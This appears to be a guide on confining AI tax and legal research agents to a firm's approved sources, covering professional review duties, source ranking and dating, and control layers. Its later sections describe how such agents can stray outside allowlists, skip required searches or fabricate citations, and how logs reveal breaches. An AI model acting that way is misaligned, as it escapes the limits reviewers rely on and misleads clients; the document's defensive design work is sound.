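# Restricting AI research agents to approved sources and recording their work for professional review

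## What a source-restricted research agent is and who answers for its work

A source-restricted research agent is software that researches professional questions, usually in tax, law or audit, and may base its answers only on material that a firm has approved in advance. This material, called the approved corpus, includes legislation, official guidance and anything else the firm accepts as authority, meaning a source that can support a legal conclusion. The agent searches the corpus, reads what it finds, drafts an answer with citations and saves a file recording its work. A qualified person, the reviewer, then checks the file and takes responsibility for the advice.

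Accountants have taken up AI for research quickly, but much of what they use is not restricted to approved sources. Blue J's *2026 AI Tax Research Solution Outlook Report* (2026), based on a survey of 1,000 US accountants in March 2026, found that 60% of respondents worked for firms that had adopted AI tax research, up from 33% a year earlier. About 90% had access to general-purpose AI for tax research, but only 46% had access to a tool built for tax. Blue J sells an AI tax research product and produced the report with CPA.com, a subsidiary of the American Institute of CPAs. The 2026 sample also included more people from large firms than the 2025 sample, so part of the rise may reflect who answered. The two companies' press release, *Blue J and CPA.com Survey Finds AI Adoption Among Tax Firms* (2026), describes the 60% as people who use AI for tax research at least weekly, but the report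 does not support that description.

### Why a language model invents sources

The agent is built around a language model, a neural network whose numerical settings, or weights, come from training on a vast body of text. Given some text, the model computes how likely each possible next word or word fragment is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Its training text included many thousands of case citations, so it reproduces their format well: two parties, a year in brackets, a court and a number. The procedure favours likely text and has no step that looks anything up or checks that a case exists. If a user asks for authority on a narrow point, the model can therefore produce a citation in the right format whether or not there is a real case behind it. Confident invention of this kind is called hallucination. A citation to a source that does not exist, or a made-up quotation,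 is called a fabricated citation. Fabricated citations have appeared in court filings and in at least one consultancy's report to a government.

In *LLM Agents in Law*, a survey of research on legal agents, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe three weaknesses of current generative models. The first is hallucination, which they treat as inherent. The second, which matters at least as much in tax, is that a model's weights stay fixed after training. A model working from memory therefore answers from the law as it stood when its developers gathered the training text, and the resulting errors are hard to spot or trace. The third is that models lose consistency over long tasks with many stages.

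Retrieval is the usual remedy for the first two. Software searches a collection for relevant passages and adds them to the model's input before it answers, so the text the model continues includes the words of the statute. Liu and colleagues describe this as moving authority from the model's internal parameters to databases that people can verify. Invention becomes less likely but remains possible, because the model still writes by the same procedure and can misstate a passage it has just received.

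### One question, from arrival to file

A research agent retrieves information in a loop. The model writes a request, such as a search query, and the surrounding software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input. The model then writes another request or begins its answer. Because the model has no direct access to the database, the firm can put its restrictions in the software, which can refuse a request regardless of what the model has written.

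Suppose a client of a UK firm bought a house in June 2016, lived in it until June 2022, then moved in with her partner and sold the house in June 2026. She wants to know how much of her gain is free of capital gains tax. An adviser gives the agent the question and the facts.

The agent starts by planning a list of smaller questions: which relief applies, what the statute provided on the date of sale, and whether any rule treats the four years away as residence. It then searches the approved corpus and opens section 223 of the Taxation of Chargeable Gains Act 1992 and the pages of the tax authority's manual that discuss it. The relief covers the months she lived in the house plus the last nine months of ownership. Up to three years of absence can also count, but generally only if the owner lives there again afterwards, and she did not. The relief therefore covers 81 of the 120 months, so 67.5%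 of the gain is exempt.

The agent drafts this conclusion with a pinpoint citation, which identifies the exact provision in the version in force on a stated date. The date matters because the final period was generally eighteen months for sales before 6 April 2020, so a model that relied on older text could arrive at 75% while citing the correct section.

The agent then records its assumptions in the workpaper, the document in the client file that sets out the question, facts, authorities, analysis, assumptions, risks, conclusion and review. It has assumed that the client did not move into residential care, a move that can lengthen the final period to thirty-six months, and that her garden is no larger than the relief allows. The surrounding software has kept an action log of every search and every document opened. If the corpus had not settled the point, the right output would have been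 an abstention, a statement that the sources do not settle it, instead of an answer. The reviewer receives the whole file.

### What the controls secure

The firm wants the agent to use the right sources, which here means the 2026 text of the statute rather than a blog post about it. It also wants to trace each statement in the draft to a passage, see which assumptions the conclusion depends on, and have a record that lets someone else reconstruct the work.

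An answer can satisfy all of these and still be wrong. The agent might search only approved legislation but overlook the rule on absences, cite section 223 accurately but miscount the months, or state that the client never went into care when she did. An action log records what the agent did, whether or not the search was careful. The controls make such errors easier to find if somebody checks, but testing is needed to find out how many remain. The professional rules therefore put much weight on the person at the end of the process.

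### The adviser's duties in the United States

The Treasury Department regulates people who represent taxpayers before the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) through binding regulations known as Circular 230. The IRS's Office of Professional Responsibility enforces them and, as Journal of Accountancy's *IRS outlines AI risks, Circular 230 duties for tax practitioners* explains, can discipline practitioners who break them. On 24 June 2026, the Office issued Alert 2026-19 on the use of generative AI in federal tax practice. *IRS Sets Introductory Guidelines on AI Use for Tax Professionals* (Bramwell, 2026) reprints it in full. According to the National Law Review, the alert concerns attorneys, certified public accountants and enrolled agents, who are tax practitioners licensed by the IRS. It quotes provisions of Circular 230 and adds the Office's view of what each one means for AI, but creates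 no new rules. The quoted provisions remain binding, while the comments are advice from the office that decides which practitioners to pursue.

Section 10.22 requires practitioners to use due diligence in preparing documents for the IRS and in checking that what they tell the IRS or a client is correct. The Office takes this to mean that practitioners must review everything the AI has written before it goes to the IRS or a client, and verify facts, citations and calculations. For the client with the house, the reviewer would open section 223 and count the months.

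The Office does not discuss paragraph (b) of the same section. Under that paragraph, as given in eCFR's *Duties and Restrictions Relating to Practice Before the Internal Revenue Service*, a practitioner who relies on the work product of "another person" is presumed diligent if they took reasonable care in engaging, supervising, training and evaluating that person. A research agent is not a person in any ordinary sense, and nothing in the alert extends the presumption to software. A partner who relies on a junior colleague's memo may still benefit from the presumption, but would presumably need to show reasonable care over how the junior used the agent.

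Competence under section 10.35 covers the technology as well as the law. The Office expects practitioners to know how an AI system develops its content, where error and bias can enter, and whether a given output is fit for use in an IRS matter. The Office's own description of the technology is a poor guide to how it works. It describes programs whose pattern recognition continually evolves so that they learn from themselves, whereas Liu and colleagues list fixed weights among the chief weaknesses of language models. An adviser who took the Office's description literally might expect an agent to pick up a change in the law on its own, when in practice somebody has to update the corpus.

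Section 10.36 requires whoever runs a firm's tax practice to take reasonable steps to ensure that the firm has adequate procedures and that staff follow them. These leaders face discipline if, through wilfulness, recklessness or gross incompetence, they fail to do so and a pattern of non-compliance results, or if they fail to correct a pattern that they know or should know about. For AI, the Office lists training staff, setting protocols for secure data handling, monitoring accuracy and vetting outside suppliers, and it wants firms to document all of this. The survey suggests that some firms may fall short. About 80% of respondents used AI for tax research weekly or monthly, but only 60% worked at firms that had adopted it. Blue J interprets the gap as possible use without the firm's approval. Blue J has an interest in that interpretation because it sells the approved alternative, but a firm's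 leaders would still need to know whether their own staff use AI without approval.

Section 10.37 covers written advice and bears most directly on the workpaper. The practitioner must base the advice on reasonable factual and legal assumptions, make reasonable efforts to ascertain the relevant facts, consider those facts, and apply the law to them. The practitioner may not rely on someone else's statements where that would be unreasonable, or take into account the chance that the IRS will never audit the return. An adviser therefore could not use an agent's judgment that a position is low risk if the agent based it on low audit rates. On AI, the Office says that practitioners must check citations, read the cases, and confirm forecasts, inputs and formulas.

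The Office's next remark matters most for design: "If the system's logic is opaque, reliance may be unreasonable under section 10.37." This seems to leave room for an agent that shows its authorities and assumptions, since the reviewer can then rely on the statute and his or her own reading of it, using the model only to find the passage. A strict reading would rule out reliance on any language model, because nobody can read the reasons for an answer off its weights. The milder reading fits better with the rest of the passage, where the Office warns against blind reliance, especially when the logic or sources are unclear, and tells practitioners to treat the output as a starting point for their own review. However, the Office has not said that citations and logs are enough, and the word "may" leaves it free to decide otherwise in a particular case.

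According to the alert, billing for hours that AI has saved may be unconscionable. The alert also covers the civil and criminal penalties for disclosing tax return information without authorisation.

### The adviser's duties in the United Kingdom

Seven UK bodies share one code for tax work, the PCRT Group's *Professional Conduct in Relation to Taxation* (PCRT, 2025). The current version took effect on 1 January 2026. The bodies are the Association of Accounting Technicians (AAT), the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants, the Association of Taxation Technicians, the Chartered Institute of Taxation, the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), the Institute of Chartered Accountants of Scotland (ICAS) and the Society of Trust and Estate Practitioners. Their members must follow the code's principles and its standards for tax planning or face disciplinary proceedings.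 The principle of objectivity now forbids undue reliance on technology, as well as on individuals and organisations. Members must also explain to clients the material risks of a tax position and the basis of the advice, which they can hardly do if the agent hasn't stated its assumptions.

In January 2026 the seven bodies added guidance on AI, which AAT publishes for its members as *Topical Guidance covering the application of PCRT* (2026). Its central instruction is to treat an AI tool's output like a junior colleague's work and review it with appropriate scepticism. The bodies pair risks with safeguards, and several pairs concern research directly.

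| Situation | Suggested safeguard |
|---|---|
| A member hears good reports of another firm's in-house tool, which uses a few trusted sources, and tries a free public tool instead | Find out which sources the public tool used and how they may have shaped the answer; judge whether the tool suits the task |
| A client or colleague asks how the tool reached its conclusion | Be able to justify the conclusion and name the sources; outline assumptions and prompts; keep copies of web pages and screenshots of prompts where relevant |
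| Staff use AI without telling senior colleagues | Set a usage policy, require disclosure and keep a record of the tools used |
| A tool built for one type of client meets a client in different circumstances | Learn which assumptions the tool contains and test the output for bias |
| The supplier releases a new version | Use it with caution until it has proved at least as good as the old one |
| The output refers to a case or statute | Confirm that the source exists, and review the output against source material and current law |

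The bodies in the first row come closest to endorsing an approved corpus. They present restricted sources as a way to limit bias, and point out that a public tool may draw on websites that favour a particular tax planning approach. They do not forbid using public tools for research, but they warn that entering client data into one without consent is likely to breach confidentiality. They also note that the same prompt can produce a different response each time, which is one reason to keep the output on file, because a reviewer who reruns the question later may not see the answer that the adviser saw.

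Most of this guidance tells members what they "should consider" or "may" do, so it does not bind them as PCRT's principles do. But ICAS's *Professional Conduct in relation to Taxation* said of an earlier edition that the code's help sheets were not mandatory, though a member in a disciplinary case might have to explain why he or she had not followed them. The AI guidance probably carries similar weight. The position on responsibility is firmer. ICAEW's *Professional Conduct in Relation to Taxation bodies publish guidance on using AI* (2026) says that members are ultimately responsible for any work they produce, and regulated firms for any work the firm prepares, whether or not AI was involved. The Financial Reporting Council has separate guidance for auditors, mainly about what goes into the workpaper.

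*Guidelines for using generative artificial intelligence if you’re a software developer*, published by the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), on 28 January 2026, covers commercial products that help customers with their taxes, such as software for submitting returns. An agent that a firm builds for its own research and never sells seems to fall outside that description, but the list of good practice fits it well. HMRC expects developers to use reliable source data, such as legislation, established case law and HMRC's own publications, to keep data sources under version control, and to update them as the law changes. Users should be able to identify the sources and understand how the software processes them. The software should also flag nuanced or complex points and suggest further investigation or a qualified adviser.

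These are expectations, and HMRC keeps the word "must" for other matters, such as the terms of use that bind developers who connect their software to its systems. It says that strengthened standards will build on the existing requirements. HMRC also expects more than the technology can deliver. It wants developers to make sure that all outputs fully comply with legal requirements, yet the same page tells them to warn users about hallucinations. Outputs can be held to that standard only if a person checks them before they go into the return. HMRC leaves this to the user, and says the software should remind users that they are responsible for the accuracy of their return.

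## Choosing, ranking and dating the approved sources

Before restricting an agent to approved sources, a firm has to decide which kinds of document to admit, which document prevails when two conflict, and which version applies on the client's dates. The agent can't easily correct a mistake in these decisions because it has access only to what the corpus contains. If the firm leaves out a court decision, the agent will draft its answer without it, and the draft won't look wrong.

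### What to admit

Acts of Parliament or Congress are the obvious starting point because they impose the tax and grant the reliefs. But ministers and departments make further law under powers given by an Act, as statutory instruments in the UK and Treasury regulations in the US, and some of it is short and easy to miss. Parliament set out the UK's current tax relief for research and development (R&D) in the Finance Act 2024, but left the start date to a separate instrument. *The Finance Act 2024, Schedule 1 (Research and Development) (Appointed Day) Regulations* (2024), available on the free law database BAILII, applies the new rules to accounting periods beginning on or after 1 April 2024. A corpus with the Act but not the instrument would lack the start date.

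Some statutes also depend on documents that are not legislation. For R&D relief, section 1119 of the *Corporation Tax Act 2009* (2009) defines small and medium-sized companies by reference to a European Commission recommendation of 2003, and section 1120 raises the recommendation's limits, for example from 250 staff to 500. Another section denies relief for cloud-computing costs that relate to certain indirect activities, which it defines by reference to paragraph 31 of a set of government guidelines. An agent limited to Acts and regulations would have neither document, so whoever chooses the sources needs to follow the statute's cross-references and include the documents they cite.

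Courts settle what disputed words in a statute mean, so without case law the agent may give those words an everyday meaning that a court has already rejected. But case law needs upkeep, because later courts overturn some of the many judgments and the firm has to record which ones still stand. A model's own assessment of whether a rule is still good law needs testing before anyone relies on it.

Official guidance is often clearer than the law it describes. HMRC's *Check what Research and Development (R&D) costs you can claim* sets out on one page which cloud costs qualify and from when. A reader of the legislation would have to piece this together from several sections and their footnotes. Guidance also shows how the tax authority is likely to treat a claim, and an adviser without it may not foresee a dispute. But guidance isn't law, and it can be wrong or late. Tax Journal's *HMRC manual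 changes* (2024) reported in July 2024 that HMRC had updated one page of its R&D manual to say that cloud costs could qualify, more than a year after the change in the law took effect.

Commentary includes textbooks, journals and other firms' web pages. It helps an agent find the right provision when the client's question uses none of the statute's words, and without it the agent may miss issues that any specialist would recognise. Its errors are harder to control, however. Uplift Tax's *Data and cloud costs* gives the right start date for relief on cloud costs, but attributes the change to the Finance Act 2022 and places it in "section 1125A" of the Corporation Tax Act. Parliament made the change in the Finance (No. 2) Act 2023, and the Corporation Tax Act has no section 1125A. An agent could copy that citation accurately from an approved page and still be wrong. A sensible compromise is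 to let the agent use commentary to find authority but never cite it as authority.

### The US Treasury's list of authorities

In US income tax, the Treasury has already drawn up a list that a firm can adopt. It appears in Treasury Regulation §1.6662-4, reproduced in eCFR's *Substantial understatement of income tax*. A taxpayer who substantially understates their income tax generally faces a penalty of 20% of the resulting underpayment. Outside tax shelters, the penalty does not apply to an item for which there was "substantial authority", which means that the authorities supporting the taxpayer's treatment carry substantial weight compared with those against it. Paragraph (d)(3)(iii) lists what counts:

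- the Internal Revenue Code and other statutes, and proposed, temporary and final regulations under them
- revenue rulings and revenue procedures, in which the IRS publishes its position for taxpayers generally
- tax treaties, the regulations under them and official explanations of them
- court cases
- committee reports and certain other records of what Congress intended
- the "Blue Book", the explanations of new tax laws by the staff of Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation
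- private letter rulings (the IRS's answers to individual taxpayers) and technical advice memoranda issued after 31 October 1976
- actions on decisions and general counsel memoranda, two kinds of internal IRS legal document, issued after 12 March 1981
- IRS information or press releases, and notices and announcements in the Internal Revenue Bulletin

The regulation excludes conclusions in treatises, legal periodicals, legal opinions, and the opinions of tax professionals. The authorities behind those conclusions may still count if they apply to the facts. An agent that finds a helpful article must therefore open the case the article discusses and rely on the case itself.

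The list is a good base for a corpus, and the Treasury also uses it for "reasonable basis", a lower standard of support (GovInfo, 2011). But it only determines what counts towards avoiding a penalty. A position can have substantial authority and still lose in court, since the standard is less demanding than a better-than-even chance of success. The weighing also includes authorities against the taxpayer, so a firm that left unfavourable rulings out of its corpus would get the wrong result even under this standard.

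Approved documents do not all carry the same weight. A revenue ruling outweighs a private letter ruling on the same issue, and a private letter ruling more than ten years old generally carries very little weight. A document also stops being authority to the extent that a body with the power to do so overrules it. For court decisions, this can depend on where the taxpayer lives, so a single "overruled" label would be wrong for some clients. If a court of appeals rejects a Tax Court opinion, the opinion remains authority for taxpayers who have no right of appeal to that court, unless the Tax Court adopts the higher court's view.

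The Treasury has also changed the list itself. The version for returns due before 1990, in GovInfo's *Title 26 CFR 1.6661-3*, excluded proposed regulations and the Blue Book, both of which now count. The firm should therefore date its list of approved source types as well as the documents.

### The firm's own past advice

A firm's old opinions are not authority under the Treasury's list. They are still tempting to include in a corpus because they contain the work of the firm's best people on facts similar to those of the next client.

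KPMG Australia built an agent, TaxBot, on this basis. TechRadar's *Think your ChatGPT queries are long?* and Scottish Financial News' *KPMG Australia slashes two weeks of tax advice work into single day* describe it, both drawing on a 2025 report in The Register of remarks by the firm's chief digital officer, John Munnelly. The firm gathered its partners' past written tax advice, which Munnelly said was "stored all over the place", often on laptops, and put it into a single retrieval system with Australia's tax code. A team then spent months writing a 100-page prompt of instructions that the model receives with each task. TaxBot takes four or five inputs, gets direction from a human expert and produces a 25-page draft. Munnelly said that it does in a day what used to take two weeks, and that only licensed tax agents may use it.

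These are the firm's own claims, and both reports come from the same source, so the second doesn't corroborate the first. Neither report gives an error rate or compares TaxBot's drafts with drafts by staff, and the firm admits that the benefits are hard to measure. The reports also don't explain how TaxBot distinguishes a partner's opinion from the tax code, which matters more here than its speed.

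KPMG Australia had already combined internal and government sources in an earlier tool, KymTax. According to iTnews' *KPMG Australia tackles tax tasks with KymTax*, the firm built it on years of internal tax documents, the Australian Taxation Office's legal database and the Federal Register of Legislation. Ben Travers, who led the firm's tax and legal practice, said that the tool's reference material came from KPMG's own know-how and that its advice would always align with the latest tax developments. It is difficult to do both, because a partner's memo reflects the law on the day the partner wrote it, and somebody has to check it against the current law before anyone uses it again.

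Retrieval can make this problem worse because many search systems rank passages by how closely they resemble the question. A memo about a software company's hosting bills will usually resemble a question about hosting bills more closely than the statute does, so the agent may read the memo's conclusion before it reads the statute. That conclusion may depend on a fact about the earlier client that isn't true of the new one. If the firm adds the agent's own drafts to the collection, the agent may later retrieve its own error as support for the same error, and three files with the same mistake may look like settled practice.

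If a firm leaves past advice out, staff would repeat work, and two of its clients might get inconsistent answers. It is safer to keep past advice in a separate collection and label each document with the date of the law it reflects. The agent can then use a memo to identify issues and authorities, but must open the current authority before relying on any point in the memo. Client confidentiality may require further limits on which files an agent can open for whom.

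Some papers in a client's file should rank higher. Under the Treasury regulation, a ruling that the IRS issued to a taxpayer gives that taxpayer substantial authority for the tax treatment it supports. This does not apply if the request misstated a material fact, the facts later changed, or the IRS or a later law modified the ruling. The corpus therefore needs a way to mark a document as authority for one client only.

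### Which source prevails

Suppose a small company has £80,000 of qualifying R&D costs, all from the second half of 2023, and the agent looks up the extra deduction the company can claim. *CFM95810*, a page in HMRC's Corporate Finance Manual, gave the deduction as 130% of the cost when it was copied in July 2026. Section 1044 of the *Corporation Tax Act 2009* gives it as 86% for expenditure from 1 April 2023. For a company paying 25% tax, the saving is £26,000 using the manual's figure and £17,200 using the statute's. Both passages come from official websites, and the manual is easier to read. The page is mainly about limits on interest deductions, which may be why nobody has corrected the figure. It also describes the abolition of another relief in April 2017 as a future event.

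If each document carries a rank, the software can tell the agent that legislation prevails over HMRC guidance. A simple order for UK tax would put legislation and binding court decisions first, official guidance second, and commentary and past advice in a separate class that cannot support a conclusion. Where sources conflict, the agent should follow the higher-ranked one and report the conflict in the workpaper, because the reviewer needs to know when HMRC's published view differs.

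Guidance can also go further than the statute. HMRC's page on R&D costs includes "staff training costs" among the staff costs that a company can claim. Section 1123 covers earnings, reimbursed employee expenses, social security contributions and pension contributions, but does not list fees paid to an outside trainer. HMRC may mean only the wages of staff while they train. An agent that treated the guidance as law could include the trainer's fee, whereas one that ranked the statute first would flag the possible conflict. A taxpayer may sometimes be able to hold HMRC to its published guidance, but that is a separate argument from what the statute allows.

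Rank cannot depend on document type alone. The government's R&D guidelines would normally rank below the Act, but their paragraph 31 has legal effect where the Act adopts it. Regulations also normally rank below Acts, but section 1126B allows the Treasury to amend parts of the Act by regulation. And once a higher court has interpreted a section, the agent should not use the section's wording alone to contradict the judgment. For these cases the corpus needs links between documents as well as ranks.

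*LawCompass* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system for Chinese law that uses ranks in this way. The system sorts the statutes it finds by their place in the legal hierarchy and cases by their standing, then instructs the model to cite the higher-ranked material first. Users can click a citation to see whether the provision is still valid. The published tests don't show whether the ranking improves answers. In a test of the search method on 20 queries, the share of relevant passages among the top five rose from 76% to 79% when the system searched with both the user's wording and a rewritten version. The keyword search puts recent material first, which is the wrong preference for a question about a past tax year.

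### One cost under three sets of rules

In this example, a small UK company spends £80,000 a year on cloud computing, all of it used directly in R&D. It makes a profit, pays corporation tax at 25% and meets the other conditions for R&D relief, including any requirement to notify HMRC of the claim in advance. The company can deduct the £80,000 from its profits like any other business cost. The question is how much tax the relief saves beyond that deduction for accounting years starting on 1 January 2023, 2024 and 2025.

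The Finance (No. 2) Act 2023, under *R&D expenditure on data and cloud computing*, added cloud computing to the qualifying costs for accounting periods beginning on or after 1 April 2023. The first year began three months too early, so the relief is nil, assuming the company bought hosting and storage. If it paid for software delivered over the internet, it might have had an argument for claiming, because the relief had long covered computer software, as Tax Adviser notes.

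The second year began after that date but before the 2024 scheme, so the company uses the old relief for small and medium-sized companies. This relief gives an extra deduction of 86% of the cost. The deduction is £68,800, which saves £17,200 in tax at a rate of 25%.

The third year falls under the 2024 scheme. Under *Research and development*, Schedule 1 to the Finance Act 2024, the company receives a credit of 20% of the cost, or £16,000, which counts as taxable income. After tax of £4,000, the credit is worth £12,000, or 15% of the cost. HMRC's *CIRD115000*, from the manual on R&D relief, confirms the 20% rate, and PwC's *United Kingdom* gives the same 15% net value for a credit taxed in this way.

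| Accounting year starting | Relief under the law for that year | Relief if the corpus holds only today's text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2023 | Nil | £12,000 |
| 1 January 2024 | £17,200 | £12,000 |
| 1 January 2025 | £12,000 | £12,000 |

A corpus that holds only today's text would produce wrong answers for two of the three years. The company would overclaim £12,000 for the first and lose £5,200 for the second.

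Older versions of the statute are essential but not sufficient. The government's website, legislation.gov.uk, can display an Act as it stood on a chosen day, and an agent might reasonably look up the law on the day the company spent the money. Section 1125 as displayed for 1 April 2023 already includes cloud computing, so if the company spent the £80,000 evenly through 2023, the agent would wrongly allow relief on the £60,000 that fell after March. Similarly, the *Corporation Tax Act 2009* as displayed for 1 April 2024 already contains the new scheme, although an accounting year that began in January 2024 stays under the old one. In both cases a footnote limits when the new text applies, but software that strips footnotes when it loads the text will remove that limit.

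Looking up the law in force on the first day of the accounting year works for cloud costs but fails for wages. The table of rates in ICAEW's *TAXguide 03/23* shows that the change from 130% to 86% depended on when the company incurred the expenditure. If £80,000 of R&D wages fell evenly across 2023, the first £20,000 would attract 130% and the remaining £60,000 would attract 86%, within one claim. Under the 2024 scheme, the law for the accounting period of the claim applies even to costs from an earlier period, according to *CIRD112310*, another page of HMRC's R&D manual. In the US, the Treasury accepts substantial authority that existed either when the taxpayer filed the return or on the last day of the tax year, so an agent may need to check both dates.

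No single lookup date works for every rule, so the corpus has to record which date determines whether each amendment applies, such as the start of the accounting period, the date of the expenditure or the date of a sale.

### What to store with each document

The table shows a possible record for the version of section 1125 that includes cloud computing.

| Field | Entry | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
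| Issuer | UK Parliament, text from legislation.gov.uk | Shows who made the rule and where the copy came from |
| Jurisdiction | United Kingdom | Keeps other countries' rules out of the answer |
| Rank | Statute, binding | Settles conflicts with guidance |
| In force from; repealed on | 1 April 2023; not repealed | Limits the search to possible versions |
| Applies to | Accounting periods beginning on or after 1 April 2023 | Picks the right version for the client |
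| Version | Text as at 1 April 2023 | Separates it from earlier and later wording |
| Retrieved on | The day the firm copied the text | Shows what the firm could have known at the time |
| Checksum | A code computed from the text | Shows whether the stored copy has changed |

The version field matters because the text under a section number can change. Section 1044(8), as enacted in 2009 in *Relief for SMEs*, gave an extra deduction of 75%. The Finance Act 2011 raised it to 100% through *Relief for expenditure on R&D by SMEs* (2011), and later Acts changed it to 125%, 130% and then 86%. An undated citation to section 1044(8) could therefore refer to any of these five rates.

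The retrieval date is separate from the in-force date because Parliament can change the law for a period that has already begun. It passed the Finance (No. 2) Act 2023 in July 2023, but the website now shows the amended wording of section 1125 in its text for 1 April. An adviser who looked in May would have seen different wording. If a client later questions advice given that May, the firm will need the copy that was available then.

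A checksum is a short code that software calculates from a document's contents, and changing even one character produces a different code. The firm should calculate it from the legal text alone, because pages on legislation.gov.uk also carry the date up to which the editors have checked for changes. A checksum of the whole page would change whenever that date was updated, even if the law had stayed the same. A matching checksum shows that nobody has altered the copy since the firm stored it, but not that the copy was accurate to begin with.

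Someone should check the "Applies to" entry by hand, at least for provisions the firm uses often. Software can read most of these rules from the website's footnotes, but the footnotes contain mistakes. The footnote to the cloud-computing words in section 1052 refers to section 1057, but the amending Act refers to section 1052. A program that relied on the footnote would attach the start date to the wrong provision.

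Guidance needs the same dates. HMRC's *CIRD135000* states that cloud costs can qualify, but the passage contains no start date. The page is in the manual's part on the reformed reliefs, and an agent that receives the passage without that heading could apply it to 2023. The firm also cannot keep only the latest version of everything, because some older guidance is still current. HMRC's *CIRD81960* directs readers to one set of R&D guidelines for accounting periods beginning up to 31 March 2023 and another for later periods.

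### Keeping the corpus current

Each part of the corpus needs a named owner, normally a qualified specialist in that area of law, who approves additions and removals. The owner records why the firm admitted a document, what rank it has and which periods it covers. A second person should check the rank and dates, since an error in either will affect every later answer that uses the document. The agent may suggest an addition when it finds a reference to a missing document, but it should not be able to add the document itself. Otherwise it could turn a persuasive blog post into an approved source.

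For UK legislation, the firm can monitor the notices on legislation.gov.uk. According to a notice on the site in mid-2026, the page for one section of the *Corporation Tax Act 2009* included all changes known to be in force by 17 June 2026. The site also has a warning that its editors may not yet have added every change to the text, and it lists the outstanding changes beside the latest version. This list does not appear when a user views the Act as it stood on a past date. A firm that downloads historical versions should therefore also check the latest version, and monitor new Finance Acts and statutory instruments separately.

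HMRC publishes a log of changes to its R&D manual, *Updates*. The log is useful for alerting the firm to a change, but some entries read only "Updating for recent changes". To find out what changed, the firm has to compare its stored copy with the new one. The owner can then decide whether the change affects any advice. *Research and Development (R&D) tax relief* (2026) is an independent example of such a comparison, marking the words that differ between the March 2025 and January 2026 versions of a government guidance page.

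Professional journals also report changes, but in less detail. Tax Journal's summary of the July 2024 manual update described cloud costs as qualifying since 1 April 2023. It omitted the accounting-period test, so an agent that relied on it would wrongly allow part of the cost in the first year of the example. A journal summary should prompt someone to fetch the source, but should not be added to the corpus.

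When a source changes, the firm also has to find the answers that relied on it. This is straightforward if every workpaper stores the identifier, version and checksum of each document it cites. If HMRC corrected the 130% figure, the firm could list every file that cited the old page and pick out those with expenditure after March 2023. The firm must keep the old version available to reviewers, marked as superseded, so that they can see what the original answer relied on.

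Earlier answers affected by a new court decision are harder to find, because no earlier file cites the decision and the wording of the statute stays the same. The owner should link the decision to the sections it interprets, so that the firm can search for answers that cite those sections. This search will miss answers that should have cited one but didn't. To find those, the firm has to search past questions by subject, which is slower and will bring up many unaffected files.

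## Keeping the agent's search inside the approved sources

Once a firm has an approved corpus, it has to keep the agent's research inside that corpus. The table lists five ways to do this, from weakest to strongest. Most firms will need several of them, because restricting one tool leaves the others unrestricted.

| Layer | What it enforces | What it costs | How a breach shows in the action log |
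|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | Nothing, though it makes compliance more likely | A few lines of text | A search outside the corpus, or an answer with no search before it |
| Domain filter on web search | Results come only from listed websites | Useful pages elsewhere; often a fee per search | A source address whose domain is not on the allowlist |
| Closed index as the only search tool | Searches return only documents the firm has loaded | Building the index and keeping it current | A call to any other tool, or a document the index does not hold |
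| No network access | Programs that the agent runs cannot reach outside sites | Live databases; more technical work | A connection attempt, which the network should have refused |
| Citation gate | No draft reaches the reviewer if it cites a document outside the index | Rejected drafts and repeated runs | A rejection that names the citation, or a released draft with no gate result |

### Instructions and domain filters

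An instruction in the prompt to use only the approved corpus makes an outside search less likely, but if the model requests one anyway, the software will run it.

LawCompass, the Chinese research system that ranks its sources by authority, relies partly on instructions to control what the model cites. It holds 220,000 statutory provisions and 100,000 court cases, and gives every source it retrieves a tag such as "statute 1" or "web 1". Cheng and colleagues tell the model to cite only these tags, but they describe no step that rejects an answer with any other citation. They also keep open web search on to cover law not yet in their database. In their abridged sample report on compensation for dismissal, the overview cites two web pages and no statute for a cap on payments to high earners.

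A domain filter is firmer because the search service applies it whatever the model writes. The main model providers offer different versions. OpenAI's filter accepts up to 100 allowed domains or up to 100 blocked ones, and each entry also covers its subdomains. It works only with the current web search tool, so an agent built on the older preview version can't use it.

The rules in Anthropic's *Server tools* are similar, but a UK tax firm would have to write its list carefully. An entry for gov.uk would apparently cover legislation.gov.uk and every local council's website, whereas www.gov.uk covers only the main government site. That site holds HMRC's manuals, but also press releases and consultation papers. A firm could narrow the entry by adding a path, the part of the address after the domain, but Anthropic supports paths only for searching. In its separate tool for fetching a page's full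 text, an entry with a path matches nothing, so an agent with such an allowlist might find a manual page but be unable to open it.

Google Cloud's *Grounding API* gives an example of excluding a list of domains from Google Search, but no example of allowing only listed domains. A firm that wants only a handful of sites can't practically exclude all the others. Google Cloud's *Grounding with Parallel Web Search* explains that Google offers an allowlist through Parallel, an outside search company. A firm can also connect the model to its own document store.

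Even a filter that works perfectly admits whole websites, so it would let through the HMRC page with the outdated 130% deduction, which is on an official domain. A web search is also unlikely to return the version of a statute that applied in 2023. The agent's queries leave the firm, so a query that includes a client's name or figures may breach confidentiality.

Software can detect breaches by comparing the addresses in the action log with the filter after every answer. OpenAI returns every address the model consulted if the developer requests it, and this list is often longer than the list of citations. One developer made this comparison and reported in a post on OpenAI's forum, *Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases*, that blocked domains had appeared among the sources in 13 of 213 tests. Someone who replied could not reproduce the fault, and the developer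 did not see it again in two or three later runs, so the post is weak evidence of how often the filter fails.

### Closed indexes, network blocks and citation gates

A closed index is a searchable copy of the approved corpus. If it is the agent's only search tool, the firm decides which documents and versions a search can return. OpenAI and Google offer closed indexes as a hosted service, where the firm uploads documents and the provider's software searches them.

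Some default settings leave gaps in the record. OpenAI's *File search* explains that the tool returns the passages it found only if the developer asks for them. A default log would therefore show what the agent cited but not what else it read. Google says only that a response "may" include citations. It also deletes uploaded files after 48 hours but keeps the searchable data, so the firm needs its own archive of the originals.

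The agent may also answer without searching the index. With OpenAI's file search, the model decides when to use the tool. Google's Gemini models also decide whether to search when they use Parallel's service, and Parallel notes that the response includes search data only if the model searched. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the Claude model searches for things that change, such as current rates, but answers directly when a question draws on established facts. It might therefore search or answer directly when asked about a relief that has been in the statute for ten years. Developers can make some tool calls mandatory, but the surrounding software should still reject an answer if the log shows no search before it.

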